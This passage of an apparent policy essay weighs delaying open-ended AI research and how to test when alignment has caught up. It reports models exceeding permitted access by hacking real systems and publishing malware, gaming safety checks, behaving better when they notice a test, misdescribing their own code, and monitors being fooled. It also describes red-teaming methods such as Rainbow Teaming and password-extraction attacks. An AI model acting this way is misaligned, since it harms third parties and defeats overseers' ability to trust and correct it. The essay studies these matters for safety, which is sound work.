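The results look much worse if safety research is less productive than estimated. At half the estimated productivity, the ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points. At a quarter, it delays development by 52 months and raises the chance by 20.1 points, to about 95%. To stay under the ceiling, the laboratory has to slow down so much that it spends years close to it, and the smaller monthly hazards add up to a larger total.

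That result depends on an awkward choice about what to hold fixed when safety research is less productive. Gan adjusted the danger of the models so that full speed always carried a 75% chance of catastrophe. One could instead leave the models unchanged, so that weaker safety research makes full speed more dangerous. At half the estimated productivity, full speed would carry a 93.5% chance of catastrophe, and the ceiling would lower it to 88.1%, though with a delay of nearly 33 months. The ceiling also stops being harmful at half productivity if the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, although it still raises the risk at a quarter of the estimated productivity.

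Other policies depend less on safety research being productive. At a quarter of the estimated productivity, an early pause that moves computing power into safety still cuts the risk by about 20 points. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down is usually harmful. Setting minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers, which leaves less for capability research, raises the risk by 5.4 points, and making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8.

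A delay "until alignment catches up" is more like a ceiling than a fixed-length pause, because it lasts until the safety problem is solved. If alignment turns out to be hard, the delay becomes very long, which is when Gan's ceiling performs worst. A fixed-length pause limits the extra months of state risk, but it might end before researchers have learned enough.

Gan's baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. If half of it no longer applies by the end of the period, learning first works only if safety research is slightly more productive than Gan estimates. The assumption that knowledge lasts is particularly doubtful for open-ended systems, because they keep changing. Shah's view that these systems need much the same safety work as ordinary AI supports the assumption, but Chen and colleagues' concern that repaired agents may unlearn a repair counts against it.

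All the model's numbers are judgements. The forecast of 75% is high compared with others that Gan cites, such as 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting risk makes the policies help less, but it doesn't change which ones help, because it scales the benefits and the dangers of waiting together. With the same productivity, the early pause that cuts a 75% risk to 40% would cut a 5% risk to about 2%.

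Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, faced the same difficulty when comparing the benefits of faster science with the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament that paired specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists' estimate of the annual risk of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. In one version of the model, using the specialists' figures, faster science is undesirable for anyone who values the future at more than about 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, only someone who places an enormous value on the distant future would oppose it.

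### Does faster progress make the world safer?

Gan's model starts when AI has already become dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider technology as a whole over a much longer period, and reach a conclusion that seems to favour speed. Let A be the level of technology, v the speed at which it rises, and δ(A) the hazard rate at each level. The cumulative risk of passing through every level is

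risk = ∫ δ(A) / v dA

Cumulative hazard has the speed of progress in its denominator, because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the hazard eventually falls far enough for the cumulative total to be finite, speeding up lowers that total. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. A permanent halt is the worst choice, because it keeps civilisation at one level of danger forever.

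Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies pay more for safety, so the hazard may rise and then fall as incomes grow. In one simulation, where civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on governments responding sensibly to the danger.

The answer is different for step risk. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is speed and ζ (zeta) is how sharply danger increases with speed. Each advance then carries a risk proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as with a fixed number of turns at Russian roulette. Going faster lowers the risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Trying two new systems at once could be more than twice as dangerous as trying them one after the other, for example if the same few people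 have to watch both.

When both kinds of risk are present, some middle speed is safest. At speed v, with a state hazard of s, a step hazard of c × v² and no safety policy, the risk per advance is s/v + c × v, which is smallest when v = √(s/c). In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

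These results concern a balanced acceleration of all technology, so they are not an argument against delaying open-endedness research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the state-risk result does not cover speeding up some technologies without the others, and they show how it can fail. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k and separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that x = (1 + t)^(−2). With k = ½, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. With k = 1½, technology grows too fast for the safety measures to keep the cumulative hazard finite, and catastrophe is certain.

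Advocates of a delay have this situation in mind, and it requires alignment to advance largely independently of the research they want to slow. If alignment researchers learn mostly by studying open-ended systems, slowing research on those systems also slows safety measures, and the example no longer applies.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that irreversibly scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People learn about the technology both by doing, as the scale increases, and by waiting, as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also cares less about harm to others, or stands to gain more than society does if things go well.

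Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee of any policy, including taxes, fixed caps and more complicated rules. This holds whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from the regulator's within the model. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, forbids the firm to go faster, and updates the limit as new evidence comes in. The firm may always go more slowly. If it does so despite having more to gain from scaling up than the regulator, it probably has a good reason, such as a worry about what it might learn next. Of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

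In an extension of the model, safety research or new laws can make a bad technology safe over time, though more slowly the further it has already scaled. The same kind of limit is still best. This supports restraint, but not specifically a freeze. A freeze that ignores new evidence would keep the cap in place even if early tests went well, or lift it on schedule even if they went badly. The model also has only one firm, which can't move the work to another country.

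### A break-even point for a single line

Open-endedness research is one line among many, and some of it might continue elsewhere during a delay. A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how much could continue before the delay no longer lowered total risk.

Let the cumulative hazard of the line without a delay be 1. Suppose that a delay halves the hazard of the work that complies with it, because alignment has improved by the time the work resumes. A fraction d of the work moves to other developers who don't wait and are k times as risky. The hazard is now

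(1 − d) × ½ + d × k

This is below 1, so that the delay helps, only if

d < 1 / (2k − 1)

If the other developers are twice as risky (k = 2), the delay lowers the total hazard only when less than a third of the work moves to them. If a quarter moves, the total hazard is 0.875, slightly below the 1 it would be without the delay. If half moves, it rises to 1.25.

The delay may also add state risk, for instance by prolonging a period in which some other danger persists. Write a for this extra risk as a share of the line's original hazard. The condition becomes

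d < (1 − 2a) / (2k − 1)

This table gives the largest share of the work that can move before the delay stops helping:

| Riskiness of the other developers | No added risk | a = 0.1 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (k = 1) | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Twice as risky (k = 2) | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| Three times (k = 3) | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Five times (k = 5) | 11% | 9% | 6% |

If a reaches 0.5, the delay can't help even if nobody moves, because the wait costs as much as the added safety saves.

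Delaying one line of research probably adds less risk than pausing all of AI, because a general pause keeps every existing system at its current level for longer, while delaying one line lets the others move on. But researchers who leave open-endedness may speed up some other dangerous line, and any risk they add there also counts against the delay.

Halving the hazard is also an assumption. At Gan's estimated rate, ordinary safety work would take about eight months to halve it, if all the knowledge applied to open-ended systems. At a quarter of that rate, it would take 32 months. If the delay multiplies the hazard of the complying work by r, it helps only when d is below (1 − r − a)/(k − r). If the delay removes only a fifth of the hazard (r = 0.8), with no added risk (a = 0) and k = 2, the limit on d falls from one third to one sixth.

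The example could still overstate the benefit of delay, because it assumes that risk is proportional to the amount of work. Much of the step risk may instead come from whoever first makes a critical advance. In that case, a single well-equipped laboratory that ignored the delay could create most of the risk, even if it employed only 5% of the researchers. On the other hand, the work that moves might go to groups with too little computing power to get far, and these might add little risk even if they were careless.

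Competitors may also change how they behave. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving advanced AI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, giving companies more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it makes that arrival safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A delay that removed some competitors could therefore change k as well as d. Whether work actually moves when governments or funders restrict it has to be judged from past cases.

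### Choosing a direction

Advocates of a delay want to change the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two competing technological paths whose potential harms are uncertain. Gans finds a motive to invest more heavily in harmful technologies, rather than spread the money across both paths as a cautious investor would. The best policy depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits. In many of the cases considered, making developers liable for harm after it happens works better than restricting research beforehand.

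This counts against a blanket delay for harms like those researchers have so far observed in self-updating agents, such as leaked personal details and unjustified refunds. A court can order compensation for those harms, but not after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. The strongest arguments for delay are about catastrophes of that kind.

In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, Gans also argues that people can discover some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, only by using the technology, so slowing it down doesn't make sense. The argument is weaker if nobody can undo the rollout. Researchers can learn from an open-ended agent at little risk while it runs in an isolated container, where it is easy to switch off, but not after it has copied itself or published dangerous knowledge.

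It may also be impossible to choose which direction research takes. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought any separation would last perhaps a decade at most. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. In open-endedness research, useful and harmful techniques are certainly close together. The archive that Clune and colleagues used to evolve coding agents would work just as well for evolving agents that find faults in other agents.

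### The overhang objection

Computing power keeps growing during a delay, so the delayed researchers will have much more of it when they return to work. Their ideas may then produce one large, sudden advance instead of several small ones. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang. Gan reports a warning from the AI Futures Project that computers left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Bostrom's 2026 paper also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

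If only one line of research stopped, other researchers would use its computers, but the delayed line would still resume with better language models and larger data centres. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model fixed and improved the code around it, so the same method with a much stronger model would start from a higher level. Clune expected that an AI-generating algorithm missing one component might improve very suddenly when somebody supplied it. A delay could make that jump larger.

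A faster restart is not necessarily more dangerous, however. In Gan's model, each advance carries the same step risk at any speed, and a laboratory that moves faster spends less time at each dangerous level. Even if nobody learns anything about safety, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later has more computing power and gets through the most dangerous months faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13.

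The objection therefore depends on whether risk rises more than proportionally with speed (ζ > 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula). That seems plausible for open-ended systems. If people can review only a fixed number of outputs a week, a system that runs twice as fast leaves more than twice as many unreviewed.

Combining the two models gives a rough idea of how large ζ would have to be for a delay to stop helping. Consider only step risk, and suppose a line resumes after 12 months. Computing power has quadrupled, so research goes twice as fast and each advance is 2^(ζ−1) times as risky. At Gan's estimated rate, a year of ordinary safety work has also cut the hazard to 0.36 of what it was. If ζ is 2, the combined hazard is 0.71 of the original, so the delay still helps. It stops helping when ζ is about 2.5, or about 1.4 if safety research is only a quarter as productive. An overhang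 is therefore a much more serious problem when safety research is weak.

Safety researchers can also use the additional computing power. In a version of Gan's model where safety research progresses faster as computing power grows, an early pause that moves resources into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 68 percentage points, compared with 55 in the standard version.

Governments could also prevent the rush by regulating what happens after the delay. In Gan's policy of learning first, the laboratory returns to its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power, so it progresses no faster than it would have without the pause. The delayed line could resume under a similar limit on its share of the computers. Inspectors would then have to tell one kind of research from another, which is harder than counting chips. Regulation would also have to continue after the delay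 ended. Under the kind of speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, the cap on computing power would rise in stages as evidence came in.

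## How would anyone know that alignment had caught up?

A delay until alignment matures ends only when someone decides that it has matured. Unless people agree beforehand on what evidence would settle the question, those for and against resuming the research will each find support for their view. Such a test is unusually hard to write for open-ended systems.

### Judging a system that keeps changing

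A developer can audit a finished model once before releasing it. An open-ended system needs a new audit after every significant change because, as Sheth and colleagues note, a certificate issued at one stage can lapse at the next. The chance of missing a fault therefore grows with the number of updates. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, and an audit misses one fault in ten. For a single finished model, the chance that a fault gets through is 0.2%. Over 50 updates it is about 10%, and over 1,000 updates about 86%. Even if audits missed only one fault in a hundred, the chance over 1,000 updates would be about 18%. Later audits might catch what earlier ones missed, but not if they miss the same kinds of fault.

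Audit tools may also stop working when the system's design changes. Many interpretability methods suit one kind of neural network, so in 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues hoped for automatic interpretability, meaning methods that could work out how an unfamiliar design functions without people analyzing it by hand. They admitted that "understanding" a network is too ill-defined to turn easily into a machine learning problem. As a first step, they suggested testing existing methods on the agents that open-ended search already produces.

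This matters less for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites only readable code. But if a search designs its own networks, an exit test would have to work on designs that nobody has seen when the test is written.

### What current tools can detect

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

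Anthropic got no warning of this from its audits before release, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Another of the incidents happened in January but was not found until August, because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as severe.

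Its researchers also checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents they had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
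| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |

These results come from known cases, so they are closer to a best case than to an error rate. One monitor missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its situation will tend to repeat that system's mistakes.

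Anthropic's interpretability analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its written statements didn't always match its internal state. Rerunning the model from points in the transcript gave clearer evidence. When researchers edited in stronger signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the document of test results that accompanies a new model, had already reported that the model was aware, as it took some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. The card also described the model's written reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

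In an outside test of Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find such sabotage very hard because they plan in text that monitors can read. That protection would weaken for a model that could plan without writing anything down.

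Nearly all this evidence comes from fixed models. The Mythos 5 system card covers only final versions unless it states otherwise. One tool tried on agents that update themselves, a monitor built by Das and colleagues, caught 71% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. If one response in a hundred were harmful, a batch of 10,000 would contain 100 harmful responses. The monitor would catch 71 of them and raise about 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

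### Models that notice the test

An exit test is useful only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older ones. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

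A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with an obvious way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% and 53% of the time. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the Fable 5.2 result held more widely, an openly announced exit test would detect only about a fifth of the real cheating.

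The same post shows how easily a human judge can be mistaken. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first assumed the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations seemed sound. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

### Pachocki's judgement

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks alignment has not caught up even with conventional AI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

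Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. They can also build on the well-behaved parts of what a model learned from human text, but later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort them to fit the goal. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations, so Pachocki considers being able to test alignment methods experimentally arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

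OpenAI's main check is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they don't write any out.

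This is a striking admission from Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, a company that is trying to automate AI research. The warning isn't entirely against OpenAI's interest, because Pachocki also wants safety requirements that would bind its competitors, but its technical details agree with what Anthropic found. But it concerns all large-scale training and is no particular reason to single out open-endedness.

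Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. Alignment could improve every year without catching up with the most capable models. If governments delayed only open-ended research, conventional models would keep improving, so a test for ending the delay would have to specify which systems alignment must be good enough for. The sensible choice is the open-ended systems that researchers would run once the delay ended, at the scale they would run them.

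### Surviving rounds of self-modification

One possible test would require a system to keep certain safety properties while rewriting itself a set number of times. After 100 rewrites, for instance, it would still have to refuse harmful requests, accept correction and report honestly what it had done.

It is hard to choose how many rounds to test. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds and failed soon afterwards, and Zhao and colleagues' agents were still getting worse after 800 steps. Suppose 60 separate copies of a system each complete 100 rounds without a failure. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 5% of such copies would fail within 100 rounds. Even if the risk per round never rises, those 6,000 clean rounds are compatible with a failure rate of one in 2,000 rounds. At that rate, a system that ran for 10,000 rounds would have about a 99% chance of failing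 at least once.

A system could also pass by hardly changing, so the test would need to require a minimum gain in capability over the same rounds. The results of the safety checks would have to stay out of the score that guides the search, or the system might learn to satisfy the checks, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

The survival test is still useful for ruling systems out, because a single clear failure after 20 rounds is strong evidence against going further. But 100 clean rounds are weak evidence that the next thousand will be safe.

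### Finding planted faults

Another test would check whether auditors' tools can find hidden faults. One team secretly builds a fault, such as leaking passwords in certain circumstances, into some copies of a system, and a second team tries to identify those copies. Regulators could then set a minimum detection rate. They would also need to set a maximum false-alarm rate, because an auditor could meet any minimum by calling every copy faulty.

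The test requires many trials. If auditors found 19 of 20 faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. To show with 95% confidence that they find at least 95% of faults, they would need to find all 59 of 59 faults.

Anthropic already uses a related kind of evidence in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific processes that produced the current models, and its direct assessment of those models. On the evidence from the adversarial processes alone, it considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

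This argument would be weaker for a system that redesigns itself, because earlier versions would be a poorer guide to later ones and the training process could change. Evaluators would have to rely more on planted faults and direct assessment.

For such systems, the team could plant the fault at a randomly chosen round and let the system keep modifying itself before the auditors look. This would test whether the auditors can still find a fault that has spread from the agent's memory into its tools and procedures. The system might sometimes remove the fault itself, which would also be useful to know.

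The main weakness of testing with planted faults is that people can plant only the faults they think of. Anthropic had seen milder forms of Mythos 5's recklessness and biased reasoning before, but it was unfamiliar with the situation that brought out these faults in Mythos 5. Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones, so a high detection rate for planted faults sets only an upper limit on confidence.

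### Predicting the next generation

Evaluators could also write down how the next version of a system will behave in a set of situations, then run it and compare. Requiring them only to do better than chance would be far too lenient. Most behaviour carries over from one version to the next, so somebody who always forecast "no change" would usually beat chance without understanding anything. A better measure compares the evaluators with that lazy forecast:

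skill = 1 − (evaluators' error ÷ error of the "no change" forecast)

Suppose a system carries out 20% of harmful requests and its next version carries out 35%. The lazy forecast, that the rate won't change, is wrong by 15 percentage points. Evaluators who predicted 30% are wrong by 5, a third as much, so their skill is about 0.67. A skill of zero would mean that their understanding of the system had not improved on the lazy forecast.

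Informal forecasts of this kind have failed recently. Four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when it's obvious that they are in a test. Developers who know how they trained a model might do better, but Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them.

Ecoffet and colleagues' idea of copying a search partway through would help explain a failed forecast. If the copies then behaved very differently, no evaluator could have predicted the outcome. If they produced similar results, the evaluators didn't understand the system well enough.

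Of the three tests, this one suits open-ended systems best, because prediction is part of what steerability means and evaluators can repeat the test for every version. But someone could do well on average by predicting 999 situations correctly and still miss the one in which the system attacks real computers, so the score would need to give severe outcomes much more weight. A system that recognised the test could also behave predictably during it and differently afterwards, so evaluators would still need planted faults to check for that.

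### How exact should the test be?

If a delay lasted until the risk from misalignment was "low", the vagueness of that word would let a developer end the delay by choosing it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the summary of its system card called this risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary 16 days later. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. Readers can't tell from these words how much evidence separates one rating from the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that decisions about risk thresholds remain "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have triggered the company's stricter category for biological weapons.

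A vague condition for ending a delay can also make the delay permanent. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment, includes the goal "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". That may be a reasonable aspiration for a company, but used as that condition, it would let opponents of the research extend the delay indefinitely by pointing to one more unsolved problem. In Gan's model, very long delays are the most likely to raise the total risk.

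On the other hand, a precise test can miss important problems. A checklist from early 2026 would have left out the exercise that Mythos 5 later failed, so the model could have passed the checklist. Developers also learn to meet a published number, sometimes without fixing the fault behind it. People using their judgement can take account of evidence nobody foresaw, as Anthropic did when it raised its own risk rating. Even Mowshowitz thinks the company's judgements usually lead to good decisions.

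The more promising arrangement is a strict procedure that leaves evaluators some freedom over the content of the tests. A law could fix minimum scores, name the people who decide and guarantee them access, while letting them add new exercises as they discover new failures. It would also have to specify what happens if they can't agree. If the delay ends on a set date unless evaluators identify a failed test, it can't continue through inertia, but developers could benefit from withholding evidence. If it continues until evaluators approve its end, anyone could prolong it by continuing to raise doubts.

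The evaluators would also need more independence than they have had. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's own document, and Anthropic could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But a reviewer who needs a developer's permission to publish can't credibly decide when a legal restriction on that developer should end. METR has since agreed wider access for its investigation of the four incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information.

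### Testing the test

Even a well-designed test may be impossible to validate without building the systems it is meant to assess. A detection rate measured on today's coding agents may not hold for an agent that designs its own neural networks, and a strict delay would prevent anyone from finding out. The August risk report lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If Clune is right that open-ended methods could improve very abruptly, small systems would be a poor guide to larger ones when an accurate test mattered most.

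Pachocki's account of past progress strengthens this objection. Two of the main advances in alignment, chain-of-thought monitoring and training on human feedback, came out of work that also made AI more capable. Nobody could have developed or checked chain-of-thought monitoring before models reasoned in writing.

But the same essay shows that building more capable systems can also make safety tools less useful, since chain-of-thought monitoring is losing its value as models improve. Evaluators can also validate a test without anyone building the most dangerous system first. They could start with small, isolated systems and predict how well both the system and their tests will perform at the next size up. The developer could build that size only if the previous forecast had held. Going from one unit of computing power to about a thousand takes ten doublings but only three tenfold steps, so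 smaller steps give evaluators more chances to notice that a test has stopped working. A sudden jump within one step could still surprise them.

This staged approach is incompatible with a complete halt, because it has to allow enough open-ended research to develop and validate the test that must be passed before the delay ends. A total ban could end only on a fixed date or on somebody's untested judgement.

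## What safety knowledge would a delay cost?

Several things, including an exit test, can't be developed without some open-ended research. Researchers have also used open-ended methods to look for weaknesses in ordinary AI models, which Clune cites as one reason to continue. A delay that stopped this work could make conventional AI less safe too. The fifth premise is that all this lost knowledge is worth less than the risk avoided, so its advocates need to know what the methods have produced.

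### Searching for ways to break a model

Developers red team a language model by trying to make it produce something harmful. People do this slowly and tend to reuse tricks they already know. Automated searches often repeat themselves too, because a search that finds one successful trick may keep producing variations of it.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by using its search to fill a grid. One side lists ten kinds of harm, such as criminal planning, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play. The search repeats four steps.

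1. It picks a prompt from one cell and chooses a different cell to aim for.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. Another model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the search keeps whichever prompt got the more harmful answer.

As in POET, solutions to one problem help solve others. A prompt that gets a model to help plan a crime may need only small changes to get it to help with hacking. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two of Meta's Llama models. A version of the search that ignored its earlier prompts did worse.

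The team then trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the prompts and tested it on 300 others from the same kind of search. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model scored almost as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But when the team ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new attacks worked. The training had helped a great deal, but less than the results on the fixed set of prompts had suggested. This is strong evidence that a search that adapts to its target can find dangers that a fixed test misses.

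*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from AI research, describes a serious flaw in an early version of the method. A classifier scored how unsafe each answer was, and the search kept the prompts with the highest scores. Some prompts were so strange that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the grid filled up with useless attacks. Comparing two answers proved harder to fool than scoring one. More recent work, such as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), also gets its best results by checking its attacks as well as varying them.

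### Finding abilities that nobody thought to test

Rainbow Teaming looks for harms that somebody has already listed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method meant to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought of. One model acts as a scientist and another as its subject. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks, invents a new one and writes code to score it. It discards any task too similar to those it already has, and the subject attempts the rest.

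With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scoring (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though less often on the hardest tasks.

The method was still finding new tasks at the end. About 27% of all proposed tasks were new enough to keep, and the rate was still around 20% after 5,000 rounds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the original scientist model, the method found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more unusual.

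These were all short text tasks, and many of the failures were harmless, such as a mistake in rearranging a sentence. The same method could look for dangerous abilities, but Lu and colleagues recommend using it to supplement existing safety tests. They also suggest that models could train on the tasks they invent, which would make the method a way to improve capabilities as well as test safety.

### How much does variety help?

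*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) provides a rare test of how much the open-ended part of such a search contributes. The test uses Gandalf, a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. The game has seven levels of defence. For example, level 3 blocks any answer that contains the password, and level 7 combines the protections of the four levels before it.

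The attackers were short programs that a language model wrote and revised. One successful attacker said that it had misheard a word and asked what the word could have been. The model suggested "godfather", which was the password. The researchers compared four ways of searching for attackers. All of them beat the first two levels every time, and these were their typical success rates on the others:

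| What the search looks for | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and variety | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Variety only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Success only | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Neither (the model just writes another attacker) | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Variety helped, especially on level 6, but a search that only tried to improve its current attacker did nearly as well on most levels. Learning from results helped much more. A delay that covered only searches for variety would therefore let safety researchers keep most of their ability to find attacks of this kind.

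The researchers also had the model write new defences and tested them on 18 strong attackers, rejecting any defence that failed to answer innocent questions. Within ten rounds, every search method, including the one that learned nothing from results, had produced defences that stopped all 18. But the attackers stayed the same, and the second run of Rainbow Teaming suggests a new search would have found more weaknesses.

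### Automated alignment research

By 2026 AI agents could do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap that weak supervision leaves. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

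*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for known faults such as deception and flattery. After six hours of trial and error, the agents on average beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

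These problems suit automation because a benchmark shows whether a method works. Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such check. When agents optimise their work to pass human review, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. This could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal in choosing ideas for new benchmarks, and that current agents are poor at finding where an AI has cheated.

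Researchers have begun to automate interpretability as well. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an evolving search to find statistical models that are accurate and easy for an AI agent to understand. That may help agents analyse data, but it doesn't necessarily help people understand AI. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that look for meaningful patterns inside a language model. The system's instructions forbid the coordinating agent to invent new tasks, so the system is automated but deliberately not open-ended.

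Most of these projects pursue a fixed score or follow a fixed procedure, so a delay limited to open-ended systems would not affect them. A broader ban on AI that does its own research would stop them. The safety knowledge lost therefore depends heavily on how the rule defines its target.

### Does safety depend on the design?

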